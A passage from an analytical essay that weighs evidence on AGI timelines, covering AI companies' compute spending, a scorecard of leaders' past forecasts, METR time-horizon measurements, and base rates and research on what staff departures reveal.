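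If Altman's memory is right, OpenAI was hedging in the same months that he announced on his blog that it knew how to build AGI. The two are compatible because the hedge was against slow sales. But he would benefit from this account even if it were false, since saying that he bought too little compute in the past helps him argue for buying more in 2026. OpenAI may have gone into consumer products because they looked profitable rather than to hedge. Fortune (2026) also covered worries in April that OpenAI had missed its revenue targets. The investor Gene Munster, whose firm owns a stake in OpenAI, pointed out that these might have been stretch targets and not the company's real projections.

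OpenAI has since dropped part of the hedge by giving up video generation to concentrate on its main language models. In Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman said these models were "going to go to AGI". Podcast Alpha reports that Altman thought the video app, Sora, "would have been super successful", but closed it to free compute for coding. Giving up a promising product is a much bigger sacrifice than making a prediction, but it mostly shows that OpenAI expected coding to make better use of the chips than video would. A company that expected AGI in 2035 could have made the same choice.

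Google spends more heavily than Anthropic, although Hassabis gives later dates than Amodei. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*, reports that Google's parent company, Alphabet, was planning capital spending of up to $185 billion for 2026, a figure it has since raised to as much as $205 billion. Anthropic had announced $50 billion for American data centres a few months earlier. Total spending would imply that Google expected AGI sooner, but spending relative to revenue would imply that Anthropic did, since $50 billion was about five times Anthropic's annual revenue and $185 billion was less than half of Alphabet's.

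Neither ranking is strong evidence of anyone's timeline. Google can use spare chips for search and YouTube or rent them to other companies, including Anthropic, and it has large profits to cover losses if it buys too many. If overbuying and underbuying were equally harmful to Google, it would buy enough chips for its median forecast of demand. A start-up with the same forecast but more to lose from overbuying might buy only enough for the 20th percentile. Hassabis also runs Google's AI laboratory but doesn't control Alphabet's budget, so the company's spending may not reflect his timeline.

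### Hedged words and hedged spending

Leaders can easily say "could" or "as early as" whatever they privately believe, so listeners can't infer much from hedged wording. They can infer more from hedged spending, because it costs money and carries risk. Anthropic paid a premium for short-term compute after ordering too little, and the 90-day clause that lets it end its contract with SpaceX also lets SpaceX do the same. A company that accepts such terms must have serious doubts about something. But the doubt could be about how fast customers will adopt AI, how far competitors will cut prices, or when AGI will arrive, and an outsider who sees the contract can't tell which.

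Large unhedged commitments are good evidence that a company's leaders expect AI to sell, but weaker evidence than their size suggests, because executives are spending mostly investors' and lenders' money, unlike an employee who decides whether to sell her own shares. A founder who would become enormously rich if demand arrived might make such commitments despite considerable doubts, since other people would bear most of the losses if it didn't.

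How a company uses its compute can reveal more about its expectations than how much it buys. In the first half of 2026, Kahn reports, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure to develop future models and $2.4 billion on serving customers. About 80% of that total went to future models, compared with half in Amodei's sketch of a typical company. If Anthropic's leaders believed that models had almost stopped improving, they could have kept much of that money as profit. They also had another reason to spend it. Amodei told Patel that a company that stopped training new models would fall behind and lose its customers. But that reason also depends on somebody's next model being noticeably better. The split is therefore good evidence that Anthropic expects substantial progress soon, but much weaker evidence that it expects the result to be AGI.

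## How the leaders' earlier forecasts have turned out

Contracts and spending give some evidence of what leaders believe, but a sincere leader can still forecast poorly. Past predictions test their judgement more directly. The table lists predictions with deadlines, and each stays open until the latest date the speaker named.

| Made | Speaker | Forecast | Deadline | Result as of 5 December 2026 |
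|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | Musk | AI "vastly smarter than humans" in less than five years | July 2025 | Missed |
| April 2024 | Musk | AI smarter than the smartest human "probably next year, within two years" | April 2026 | Missed |
| March 2025 | Amodei | In three to six months, AI will be "writing 90 percent of the code" | September 2025 | Missed |
| March 2025 | Amodei | In twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes "essentially all of the code" | March 2026 | Missed, though "may" allowed for that |
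| March 2025 | Anthropic | "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | June 2027 | Open |
| October 2025 | Altman | An automated AI research intern by September 2026 | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measurements |
| October 2025 | Altman | An automated AI researcher by March 2028 | March 2028 | Open |
| January 2026 | Amodei | "we might be six to 12 months away" from AI doing most or all of what software engineers do | January 2027 | Open |
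| January 2026 | Musk | AI smarter than any human by the end of 2026, or in 2027 at the latest | December 2027 | Open |
| May 2026 | Clark | "more likely than not" (over 60%) that an AI can build its own successor | December 2028 | Open |
| August 2026 | Altman | OpenAI will declare AGI internally by December | December 2026 | Open |

### The forecasts that have come due

Musk has missed two deadlines. AI now beats experts at some tasks, but it is not smarter overall than the smartest people, and in January 2026 Musk was still predicting that it would be. His forecast that month put AGI almost as far away as his April 2024 forecast had. In the 21 months between them, the latest date he gave moved back 20 months, from April 2026 to the end of 2027.

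Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, published in November 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, judged that the 90% forecast had failed, though he called the situation "somewhat complicated". The reading most favourable to Amodei is that he meant Anthropic's own code, but the company was still reporting a share of "more than 80%" in June 2026, nine months after the deadline for 90% and three months after the deadline for nearly all. Greenblatt also thinks the share of code is a poor measure of progress. In late 2025, AI was probably writing most of the code that Anthropic kept, yet employees said it made them only 20% to 40% faster.

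OpenAI did better with its goal of building an AI research intern. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI (2026) announced on 6 September that it had reached the goal "according to our measurements". It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI set the goal, defined it and measured the result itself. The definition gives no minimum success rate, so a system that usually fails at the longer tasks could still qualify.

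In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares forecasts based on benchmarks with data from inside OpenAI and Google. His ratios imply that in September, AI could reach an 80% success rate only on tasks that would take a person about 12 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. He discusses the objection that some of the tasks may have been impossible. If 15% were, a perfect model would succeed only 85% of the time however short the tasks, and a slightly worse one could fall below 80% even on short tasks. His figures are therefore good evidence that OpenAI's intern is not dependable, but weak evidence that AI can't do longer work.

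OpenAI next hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028, according to *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (Chen, 2026). Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, presented the dates as internal goals and said that OpenAI "absolutely may be quite wrong about them". Altman's forecast for this December is a poor test of his foresight because OpenAI decides whether to declare AGI.

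Clark's forecast will be easier to judge. He told Axios that a person could tell the system to make a better version of itself, and it would do so "completely autonomously". A system that still needed researchers to choose the experiments would not meet that description. But he put the probability at a little over 60%, so he could be a good forecaster and still be wrong this time.

### Greenblatt's test of "early 2027"

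Greenblatt wanted to make Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI specific enough to fail. He argued that a system matching Amodei's description should be able to:

- carry out AI research with little or no human help, at least as fast as human researchers would advance it
- do all or nearly all the remote scientific work of any one company or laboratory, in most relevant fields, once it has the necessary background
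- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, with enough copies to cover perhaps a quarter or more of that work in the United States

He thinks the prediction clearly fails if AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027. He expects the automation of AI research to be the easiest to judge, at least for people inside the companies. He assumed Anthropic meant a probability of about 50%, and put his own at 6%.

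The arrival of powerful AI by the deadline would favour Anthropic's forecast more strongly than its absence would favour Greenblatt's. Anthropic's forecast gives a 50% chance of arrival by then, and Greenblatt's gives 6%. Suppose someone starts out thinking each forecast is equally likely to be the better one. If powerful AI has arrived by the deadline, the likelihood ratio is 50 to 6 in Anthropic's favour, and their confidence in Anthropic's forecast rises from 50% to 89%. If it hasn't, the ratio is 94 to 50 in Greenblatt's favour, and their confidence in Greenblatt's forecast rises from 50% to 65%.

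Greenblatt wanted to check Anthropic's timeline before 2027. As far as he knew, the company's only prediction for early 2026 was Amodei's about code, so he wrote others on its behalf. He started from *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, and shortened its timetable to about 60% of its original length so that powerful AI arrived in March 2027.

| Date | Speed of research engineers | What AI can do inside the company |
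|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times normal | Usually completes tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Usually completes two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Usually completes tasks of many months, and 90% of those that take a few weeks |
| December 2026 | Not given | Does all or nearly all research engineering |
| February 2027 | Not given | Does all or nearly all AI research |

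Greenblatt expected progress to be three to four times slower. He thought December 2026 would look roughly like the row for March, with engineers working about 1.75 times as fast and AI typically completing tasks nearly a day long. His main reason was that earlier trends pointed to much later dates. He also expected the last few missing skills to take a long time, and thought one to four years might pass between automating engineering and building powerful AI. He had most sympathy for the counterargument that AI could barely do software work on its own 18 months earlier, so another 18 months might be enough to automate it fully.

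Greenblatt has been much closer on the length of tasks. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported that public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours half the time. Greenblatt's rough rule is to halve METR's figure to estimate what AI can do on a company's own engineering tasks. That gives 13.5 hours, or a little under two working days. The June milestone was two weeks, or about 80 working hours. Even if the length keeps doubling every 3.6 months, as METR found, reaching that milestone will take about nine more months.

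AI also still needs help with judgement. METR tried having models design new tests of AI, but its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to an MIT Technology Review account relayed in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). OpenAI wrote in September that people there still set research priorities and decided which ideas to pursue. Its AI therefore did not meet Greenblatt's condition for AI research.

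Anthropic's prediction looks much better on the pace of progress, though. Greenblatt estimated that making engineers ten times as fast might speed up overall AI progress by only about 70%. Estimates METR published in November imply that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's progress by roughly that much. If Greenblatt's conversion is right, Anthropic's engineers were well past even the September milestone. He had put the chance of a speed-up of more than ten times by the end of 2026 at only 15%.

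These two comparisons are hard to reconcile. METR may have overestimated the acceleration, or AI may be helping with parts of research other than engineering, in which case engineers needn't be ten times as fast. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small experiment that bears on this. People were randomly assigned one of two Anthropic models and had eight hours to make an AI training script run faster. Those using the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to match what people with February's Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The combined speed-up over working without AI would be about 3.2 times if Opus 4.6 made people 1.8 times as fast, which is close to Greenblatt's June milestone, or about 2.2 times if it made them only 1.2 times as fast. Both figures are above the 1.75 he expected and far below ten, but this was a pilot using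 a single task.

In February, Amodei himself gave Patel a later date than Anthropic's official prediction. Greenblatt wrote that he knew of nobody at the company apart from Amodei and Clark who expected powerful AI as early as the official prediction. If that prediction fails in July, it will therefore count mostly against the judgement of those two leaders rather than that of Anthropic's researchers.

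### Why METR's 27 hours can't be compared directly with a forecast of 16

Greenblatt extended METR's earlier trend to forecast about 16 hours for the end of 2026. METR measured its 27 hours on different tasks, so the higher figure may not mean that progress was faster than he expected.

A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation calculates it. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long their successful attempts take. Each model tries the same tasks, usually six times. METR then fits a curve in which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. One way of writing it is:

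chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. Greenblatt's trend gave 16 hours at a 50% success rate and 3 hours at 80%, which makes k about 0.83. A model on that curve would complete about 32% of tasks that take a person 40 hours. A company can therefore truthfully say that its AI does work that takes a person several days, even though the AI is still unreliable on work that takes an afternoon.

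The time horizon doesn't measure how long the AI itself works, which is usually much less. A model can also fail at tasks shorter than its time horizon. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR warned that its old tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, so they could hardly have shown whether Greenblatt was right. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) illustrates the problem with METR's estimate of Opus 4.6's time horizon, which was about 12 hours with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

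In November METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and the 27-hour figure comes from the ones with checkable answers. A rough calculation suggests that the new tasks are harder than old tasks of the same length. The best model in late 2025 had a time horizon of about five hours on the old tasks. If that had doubled every 3.6 months, it would have reached about 50 hours a year later, nearly twice the 27 hours METR reported.

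The human times are uncertain too. In the January 2026 version of the test, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 long tasks and used estimates for the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a plausible systematic error in the human times would raise or lower all time horizons by a factor of 2.3, which is more than the difference between 16 and 27. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so it is better evidence of how quickly AI is improving than any single figure in hours.

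Even the doubling time reflects different amounts of progress at different points on the scale. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth came from this easier range, which AI passed long ago.

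### How sceptics and outside forecasters have done

Forecasters outside the companies have also made large errors, and many of them underestimated how fast AI would progress. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, organised a contest in which professional forecasters predicted AI's score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. They expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the best model scored 50.3%. By early 2022, the safety researcher Paul Christiano had put the chance of an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025 at 8%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is known for warning that dangerous AI may come soon, had put it at a little over 16%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

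Cotra, who now works at METR, tried to correct for this kind of mistake and may have gone too far. In January 2026 she predicted that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. In March she decided this was much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours. METR's 27 hours is close to her January prediction. On the old tasks the figure might have been nearer 50 hours, between her two forecasts.

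The group behind *AI 2027* has revised its forecasts more than once. Events at first moved more slowly than its scenario predicted, and AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated their pace at about 65% of the scenario's. FutureSearch, a forecasting company whose staff had studied the group's models and expected slower progress, reports that the group moved towards the company's view during 2025 and away from it again early in 2026. A year after the scenario was published, FutureSearch's forecasters found many of its predictions "scarily close" to what had happened.

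Then METR's report on Anthropic surprised even the group's most aggressive forecaster. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, none of their models had given more than a 4% chance of a factor that large by November. Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that AI able to replace a company's whole research staff would arrive before 2029, the earliest date in the group. Now all of them expect it in 2027. These forecasters have no AI company to promote, but they based this very large revision largely on evidence they can't examine.

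AI researchers' forecasts in surveys have also moved earlier. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, note that the median date for machines outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 between two successive surveys. Neither date has arrived, so the revision does not yet show that the earlier forecast was wrong. The report also points out that few forecasts in the field have come due, so nobody can tell which methods are reliable.

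Sceptics' forecasts have done no better by the same standard. Gary Marcus predicted in August 2024 that the AI bubble would soon collapse, but AI companies have since grown enormously. Unlike Musk's forecasts, LeCun's view that language models will never reach humanlike intelligence has no deadline, so it could be proved wrong but never confirmed.

### What research on other executives suggests

Overconfidence is common among executives outside AI. In 2013 the economists Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey published a study of forecasts that American finance chiefs had made over ten years. Each quarter, the executives gave a range that they were 80% sure would contain the stock market's return over the next year. The return fell inside the range only 36% of the time. Executives who were overconfident about the market tended to be overconfident about their own companies too.

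The finance chiefs gained nothing by giving researchers too narrow a range, so the finding suggests that AI leaders could be sincere and still far too sure of themselves. If the errors follow a bell curve, an 80% range that contains the outcome only 36% of the time would have to be about 2.7 times as wide to contain it 80% of the time. If a leader is 80% sure that AGI will arrive between the end of 2027 and the end of 2031, with the end of 2029 as the midpoint, the corrected range would run from mid-2024 to mid-2035. But AGI can't arrive in the past, so the forecaster has to remove the part of the curve before December 2026 and rescale the rest, which moves the midpoint to spring 2031.

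A leader whose ranges are too narrow can therefore give dates that are too early without being biased towards optimism. We can only guess how much to correct AI forecasts, since stock returns are extremely hard to predict, whereas AI progress has followed fairly steady trends.

### Which way the leaders have erred

All four missed forecasts in the table were too early. This is weaker evidence of a bias than it seems, because two came from Musk and the other two from a single answer by Amodei. People also quote bold predictions more than cautious ones, so a forecast that proved too slow would be unlikely to become famous. Leaders have sometimes underestimated progress too, as when Altman did not expect AI to solve the Navier–Stokes problem so soon. In 2011, Shane Legg gave even odds of AGI by 2028, an estimate that still looks reasonable 15 years later.

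The record only weakly supports the idea that leaders predict capabilities better than economic effects. OpenAI met a narrow research goal on time, but Musk's failed forecasts were about capabilities. The leaders' clearest economic mistake has been expecting people to change how they work sooner than they did. Altman made this mistake about software companies after GPT-4, and it may explain part of the error in Amodei's forecast about code, since engineers had to choose to let AI write it. Amodei's forecast about entry-level office jobs gave a range of one to five years, so it won't be settled until about 2030.

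Customers have bought AI faster than Amodei or Greenblatt expected, while changing their own work more slowly than Altman expected. Even if sales stopped growing in the fourth quarter, Anthropic's revenue for 2026 would be about at the top of the range Amodei gave in December 2025. Greenblatt expected AI companies' combined revenue to reach around $100 billion a year by May 2027, and Anthropic alone was already selling at about two-thirds of that rate in the third quarter of 2026.

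There is therefore some reason to expect AGI later than a company leader predicts, particularly if the leader is Musk, but much less reason to push back the predicted date for a narrow goal the company is already working towards. An outside forecaster's later date isn't necessarily safer to rely on, since outsiders have often underestimated the pace of progress.

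## How often people leave AI companies, and what turnover has revealed in other industries

Because the leaders' forecasts have a mixed record, some observers look to their employees for better evidence. People leave companies every year, usually for reasons unrelated to AGI, so observers need to know the base rate, the share of staff who leave in an ordinary year, before they can learn anything from a resignation.

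### How many people leave

The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) used LinkedIn profiles to measure how many AI company employees were still there at the end of their second year. A company that keeps 80% of people for two years loses about 11% a year, since 0.894 × 0.894 is 0.8. Nolan (2026), *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports newer figures from Zeki, a British data company. Zeki tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies, excluding managers and executives, and compared the number joining with the number leaving.

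| Company | Still there after two years | Implied loss per year | Technical staff hired for each one who left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 20% | 3 (2025) |

The retention figures are rougher than they look because they come from LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves and may be slow to update. Meta's figure covers the whole company, because LinkedIn does not list its AI division separately. Anthropic's covers people hired between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, so it leaves out most of today's staff. The company had only 240 employees in early 2023, according to *AI Talent Benefits & Compensation Guide 2026* (2026), so its two-point lead over DeepMind amounts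 to about five people and means very little. Its lead over OpenAI is too large to dismiss this way. SignalFire left out xAI because it was too new.

Zeki's ratios are harder to interpret because they combine hiring with leaving. A laboratory that hires 240 people and loses 20 has a ratio of 12 to 1. The ratio falls to 2 to 1 if it loses 120 people instead, but also if it still loses 20 and hires only 40. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in spring 2023 to about 2 in summer 2026, and the ratio alone doesn't show how much of that came from people leaving. Growth in staff equals hires minus exits, so anyone who knows the growth rate can estimate the exits:

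exits = growth / (ratio − 1)

Nolan reports that research and engineering staff have grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic since 2022 and by 97% at OpenAI. For every 100 of these staff at the start of a year, Anthropic would then lose about 7 (152/21) and OpenAI about 21 (97/4.7). These estimates are rough because the growth rates are averages over several years and the ratios are for 2025. Still, OpenAI loses people faster than Anthropic by either method.

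None of these rates is unusual for the technology industry. At twelve large technology companies, SignalFire (2026) found yearly turnover of about 9% among engineers and 13% among sales and design staff. New employees tend to leave sooner than longer-serving ones, so studies that follow new hires usually find higher turnover. In SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025), just over half of engineers stayed for four years, which works out to a loss of about 15% a year.

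Many people who leave an AI company join another. Zeki found that 25% of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. In 2025 SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and nearly eleven times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse. SignalFire attributed some of this to Anthropic being the fashionable newcomer and DeepMind having a larger, longer-serving staff to recruit from.

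### Ten famous exits in a year

Suppose a company has 5,000 employees and 12% of them leave each year. It loses 600 people a year, or about 12 a week. If 100 employees are well known enough for their resignations to make the news, and they leave at the same rate as everyone else, 12 of them will leave in an average year. The number will vary by chance, falling between about 6 and 18 in roughly 19 years out of 20. Ten such departures in a year could therefore happen without anything unusual going on.

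Famous exits are also likely to bunch together. If they happen at random and average one a month, 63% of years will have at least one month with three or more, and about a fifth of years will have at least one month with four or more. Real departures should bunch more than this, since friends leave together and a single reorganisation can displace several people at once.

Departures reported as heavy losses can reflect an ordinary rate of turnover. Thirteen of the 29 people who wrote the 2021 paper on AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, have since left the company. Nolan describes these as heavy losses, but over five years they come to about 11% a year, almost the same as the rate for DeepMind's new employees in the table. The timing of the departures was more unusual than their number. John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize with Hassabis, left for Anthropic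 in June 2026, and two of his AlphaFold colleagues soon followed him.

### Why people ordinarily leave

Share grants encourage employees to stay until a particular date and then leave. At American technology companies, an employee typically earns a grant over four years. She gets nothing if she leaves in the first year, a quarter of the grant at the end of that year, and the rest in instalments. She normally keeps the shares she has earned, called vested equity, after leaving. If her grant is worth $8 million and she leaves after three years, she keeps $6 million and gives up $2 million. If she leaves a year later, she gives up nothing, unless the company has awarded her more shares in the meantime, as companies often do to keep people.

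Vested shares in a private company are hard to sell, because they do not trade on a stock exchange and the company can usually block a sale. Some companies therefore arrange for outside investors to buy shares from employees. An employee may wait for such a sale before leaving, and may then have enough money to retire or start a company. A rising share price gives employees more reason to stay until their remaining shares vest, but also makes them more likely to have enough money to leave once they can sell their vested shares.

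A stock market listing has a similar effect on a larger scale. Companies that go public usually bar employees from selling their shares for about six months. If Anthropic goes public this winter and does the same, many of its staff will first be able to sell in mid-2027, close to the deadline for the company's forecast of powerful AI. If many people resigned that summer, observers could easily misread the departures as a judgment on the forecast.

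A competitor can offset the incentive to stay for unvested shares by paying employees for the shares they would lose. Three current and two former DeepMind employees told Nolan that people were leaving partly because of cash-heavy offers from Meta and Microsoft, and partly to get shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies went public. They also mentioned low morale and frustration with Google's position in the AI race. Competitors' offers depend on their own budgets and plans, so several people can leave a laboratory at once even if nothing inside it has changed.

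Investors' enthusiasm for new AI companies has the same effect. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, left after nearly 13 years to start Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a 27-year veteran, left with three colleagues to found Discovery Loop. A researcher who has wanted to run her own laboratory for years may leave only when someone offers to fund it.

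People also leave over computing power and credit. A researcher can do little without chips, and every company has to choose which projects get them. Bill Peebles, who led Sora, left OpenAI the same year it closed the app to free up computing power. Scientists earn their reputations by publishing. Nolan, citing the Financial Times, writes that DeepMind made publishing harder in 2025 by introducing a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some papers about generative AI. One former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 thought they were going to a research laboratory and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google".

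Exhaustion is harder to measure because few people give it as their reason for leaving. Someone worn out by months of preparing a model may well wait until its release to resign, and the timing will look significant to outsiders.

### OpenAI's executives in 2026

OpenAI's recent departures show why a base rate has to fit the group in question. The company had about 4,500 employees before it set out to reach 8,000 by the end of 2026. At 18% annual turnover, a company that size would lose more than 230 people in three and a half months. 智东西's *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026) counted at least 11 executives and project leaders who left between April and mid-July, a small fraction of that total. But few people at OpenAI are that senior, and if there were 60 of them leaving at the same rate, about three would go in that time. Eleven is too many to put down to chance, so something unusual was happening.

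Most of the known explanations for the departures concern OpenAI's structure. The company was cutting back video, hardware and scientific projects to focus on products that make money, and several of the people who left had run those projects. Three leaders of Stargate, its data-centre programme, went to Meta. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, left in a reorganisation that put one executive in charge of both research and safety, according to *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026).

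The most senior departure had a medical cause. Fidji Simo, who was second only to Altman, told staff in July that she was stepping down because a chronic illness had worsened, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure*. Her title had changed from head of applications to head of "AGI deployment", and she announced her departure on the day OpenAI released GPT-5.6, so it could easily be mistaken for a signal about AGI.

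By late August, more than a dozen executives had left OpenAI. Its data-centre chief, Chris Malone, had also just left. InternetUA's *Керівники OpenAI звільняються з компанії* (2026) called his departure striking because computing power is OpenAI's main advantage over its competitors. But Malone had once reported directly to Brockman, and a reorganisation had put his team under a vice president. OpenAI had also divided most of his job among three other executives before he left, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI data center chief leaves the company as exec exodus continues*.

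The reorganisation is evidence about OpenAI's strategy, but not about its timeline, since a company might cut side projects whether it thought AGI was near or far away. Some people also leave and return. Barret Zoph left OpenAI in September 2024, came back, ran its sales to businesses, and had left again by July 2026.

### What exits and share purchases reveal in other industries

Economists have found that insiders' decisions reveal private knowledge in several settings. *Employee turnover and firm performance* (Li, Lourie and colleagues, 2022) measured turnover from employees' online profiles and found that companies with higher turnover had lower profits and slower sales growth in the next quarter. In a 2020 draft covering 3,612 American companies, one extra percentage point of turnover went with a return on assets 1.1% lower in the following quarter, according to *Employee turnover is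 costly* (klementoninvesting). The link was stronger for small and young companies and where employers were competing hard for workers, which describes AI start-ups fairly well. It disappeared where turnover was very low.

Other research finds a much weaker connection. *Meta-Analytic Review of Employee Turnover as a Predictor of Firm Performance*, by Julie Hancock and colleagues, combined 48 samples and found a correlation of only −0.03 between turnover and profits, according to Boudreau. Turnover therefore accounted for about 0.1% of the differences in profit.

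Even a strong link between departures and falling profits wouldn't prove that the people leaving knew anything in advance, because losing experienced staff might itself reduce profits. Agrawal, Hacamo and Hu (2020), in *Information Dispersion Across Employees and Stock Returns*, tried to separate the two explanations using the CVs of about a million people who had worked at large American companies. An investor who each month bought shares in the companies that were keeping and attracting staff, and bet against those losing the most, would have earned about 5% a year more than standard models of risk predict. The effect was stronger at companies where replacing people was cheap, which is hard to explain if the departures themselves hurt the companies.

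Agrawal and colleagues also found that the movements of engineers, scientists and middle managers were highly predictive, while those of other staff were less so. Departures were associated with higher costs later but had no significant connection with revenue. Engineers may see that a project is running over budget long before investors do, but they may not know any better than investors how many customers will buy the result.

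The closest parallel to a prominent resignation comes from company boards. *Do independent director departures predict future bad events?* (Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz, 2015), a working version of a study published in 2017, followed 16,497 independent directors at 2,282 American companies from 1999 to 2010, when 7,154 directorships ended. It checked whether each company suffered a bad event in the next twelve months, such as a shareholder lawsuit, a correction to its accounts, a badly received takeover or a collapse in its share price.

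Across all departures, they found no connection with bad events. They then built a statistical model of how likely each director was to stay, based on factors such as age, poor attendance and a recent appointment to another board. They counted a departure as a surprise if the model had put the director's chance of staying another year above 75%, and about 30% of departures met this test. In an average year 18.8% of companies had a bad event, but a surprise departure raised the probability by about three percentage points.

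Fahlenbrach and colleagues looked at 124 directors who had died in office to check whether losing a director had itself caused the trouble. A death leaves the same gap on the board as a resignation, but its timing doesn't depend on what the director expects to happen at the company. Bad events did not become more common after these deaths, so the directors who resigned had probably seen trouble coming.

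This is strong evidence that insiders act on what they know, but a single resignation is weak evidence of trouble. Going from 18.8% to about 22% multiplies the odds by 1.2. If a researcher's surprising exit were equally informative about AGI, a listener who started at 50% would move to about 55%. Directors also have access to the accounts and a reputation to protect, and a lawsuit within the year is a much more definite event to foresee than AGI.

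Nobody has built such a model for AI researchers. Observers tend to call a departure surprising when the person is famous, even if it was predictable. A proper test would first account for whether the researcher had just finished vesting, lost a project or got a new manager. It shouldn't rely on farewell messages, since Fahlenbrach and colleagues cite research finding that directors generally don't give their true reasons for leaving.

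Employees' purchases of their company's shares can be as revealing as their departures. Many companies let ordinary employees buy shares at a discount, usually 15%. Babenko and Sen (2016), in *Do Nonexecutive Employees Have Valuable Information?*, sorted companies by how much their employees bought. Shares in the top quarter of companies did 10% better over the next year than those in the bottom quarter. An early version, Babenko and Sen (2010), *Do non-executive employees have information?*, used 411 companies and found that those whose employees bought more were also less likely to have to correct their accounts later. It argues that these purchases are more trustworthy than executives' trades because companies don't publish them, so employees aren't trying to impress anyone, and because adding up thousands of small decisions averages out individual quirks.

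The nearest equivalent at a private AI company would be the percentage of employees who decline to sell their shares when investors offer to buy. That would show how confident employees were in the company at that price, although some may sell for other reasons, such as to buy a house.

These studies measure average differences across hundreds of companies, which are a weak guide to any one company or to the handful building the most advanced AI. If a company's yearly share return typically strays 35 percentage points from its average, a company from the top quarter in Babenko and Sen's study, with a 10-point advantage, would beat one from the bottom quarter only about 58% of the time.

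### News about a company and news about a technology

This research is most useful for comparing AI companies. If DeepMind's engineers keep moving to Anthropic and few come back, they probably see better prospects there for research, pay or the value of the shares. An investor choosing between the two companies should take that seriously, especially since Agrawal and colleagues found that following employees' movements earned about 1.1% a month in the three years after a company went public, when investors had little else to judge it by.

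AGI differs from company-specific news because several companies are building it with similar methods. If researchers everywhere became convinced that it was two years away, they would have no new reason to prefer one company to another, and their movements between companies might not change. The stock market studies couldn't detect such a shared belief, because they measure how some companies perform relative to others, and anything that affects all of them equally cancels out.

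It is also unclear whether such news would make people leave or stay. A director who expects a scandal has an obvious reason to resign, but a researcher who expects AGI soon might stay to help build it, leave in protest, or move to the company she trusts most with it.

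## The argument that nobody would leave a company close to AGI

Many argue that a company can't be close to AGI if it keeps losing its leading people, because nobody would leave one of the greatest inventions in history a year before it works. The argument became famous in August 2024, when three senior people at OpenAI seemed to leave at once.

### August 2024

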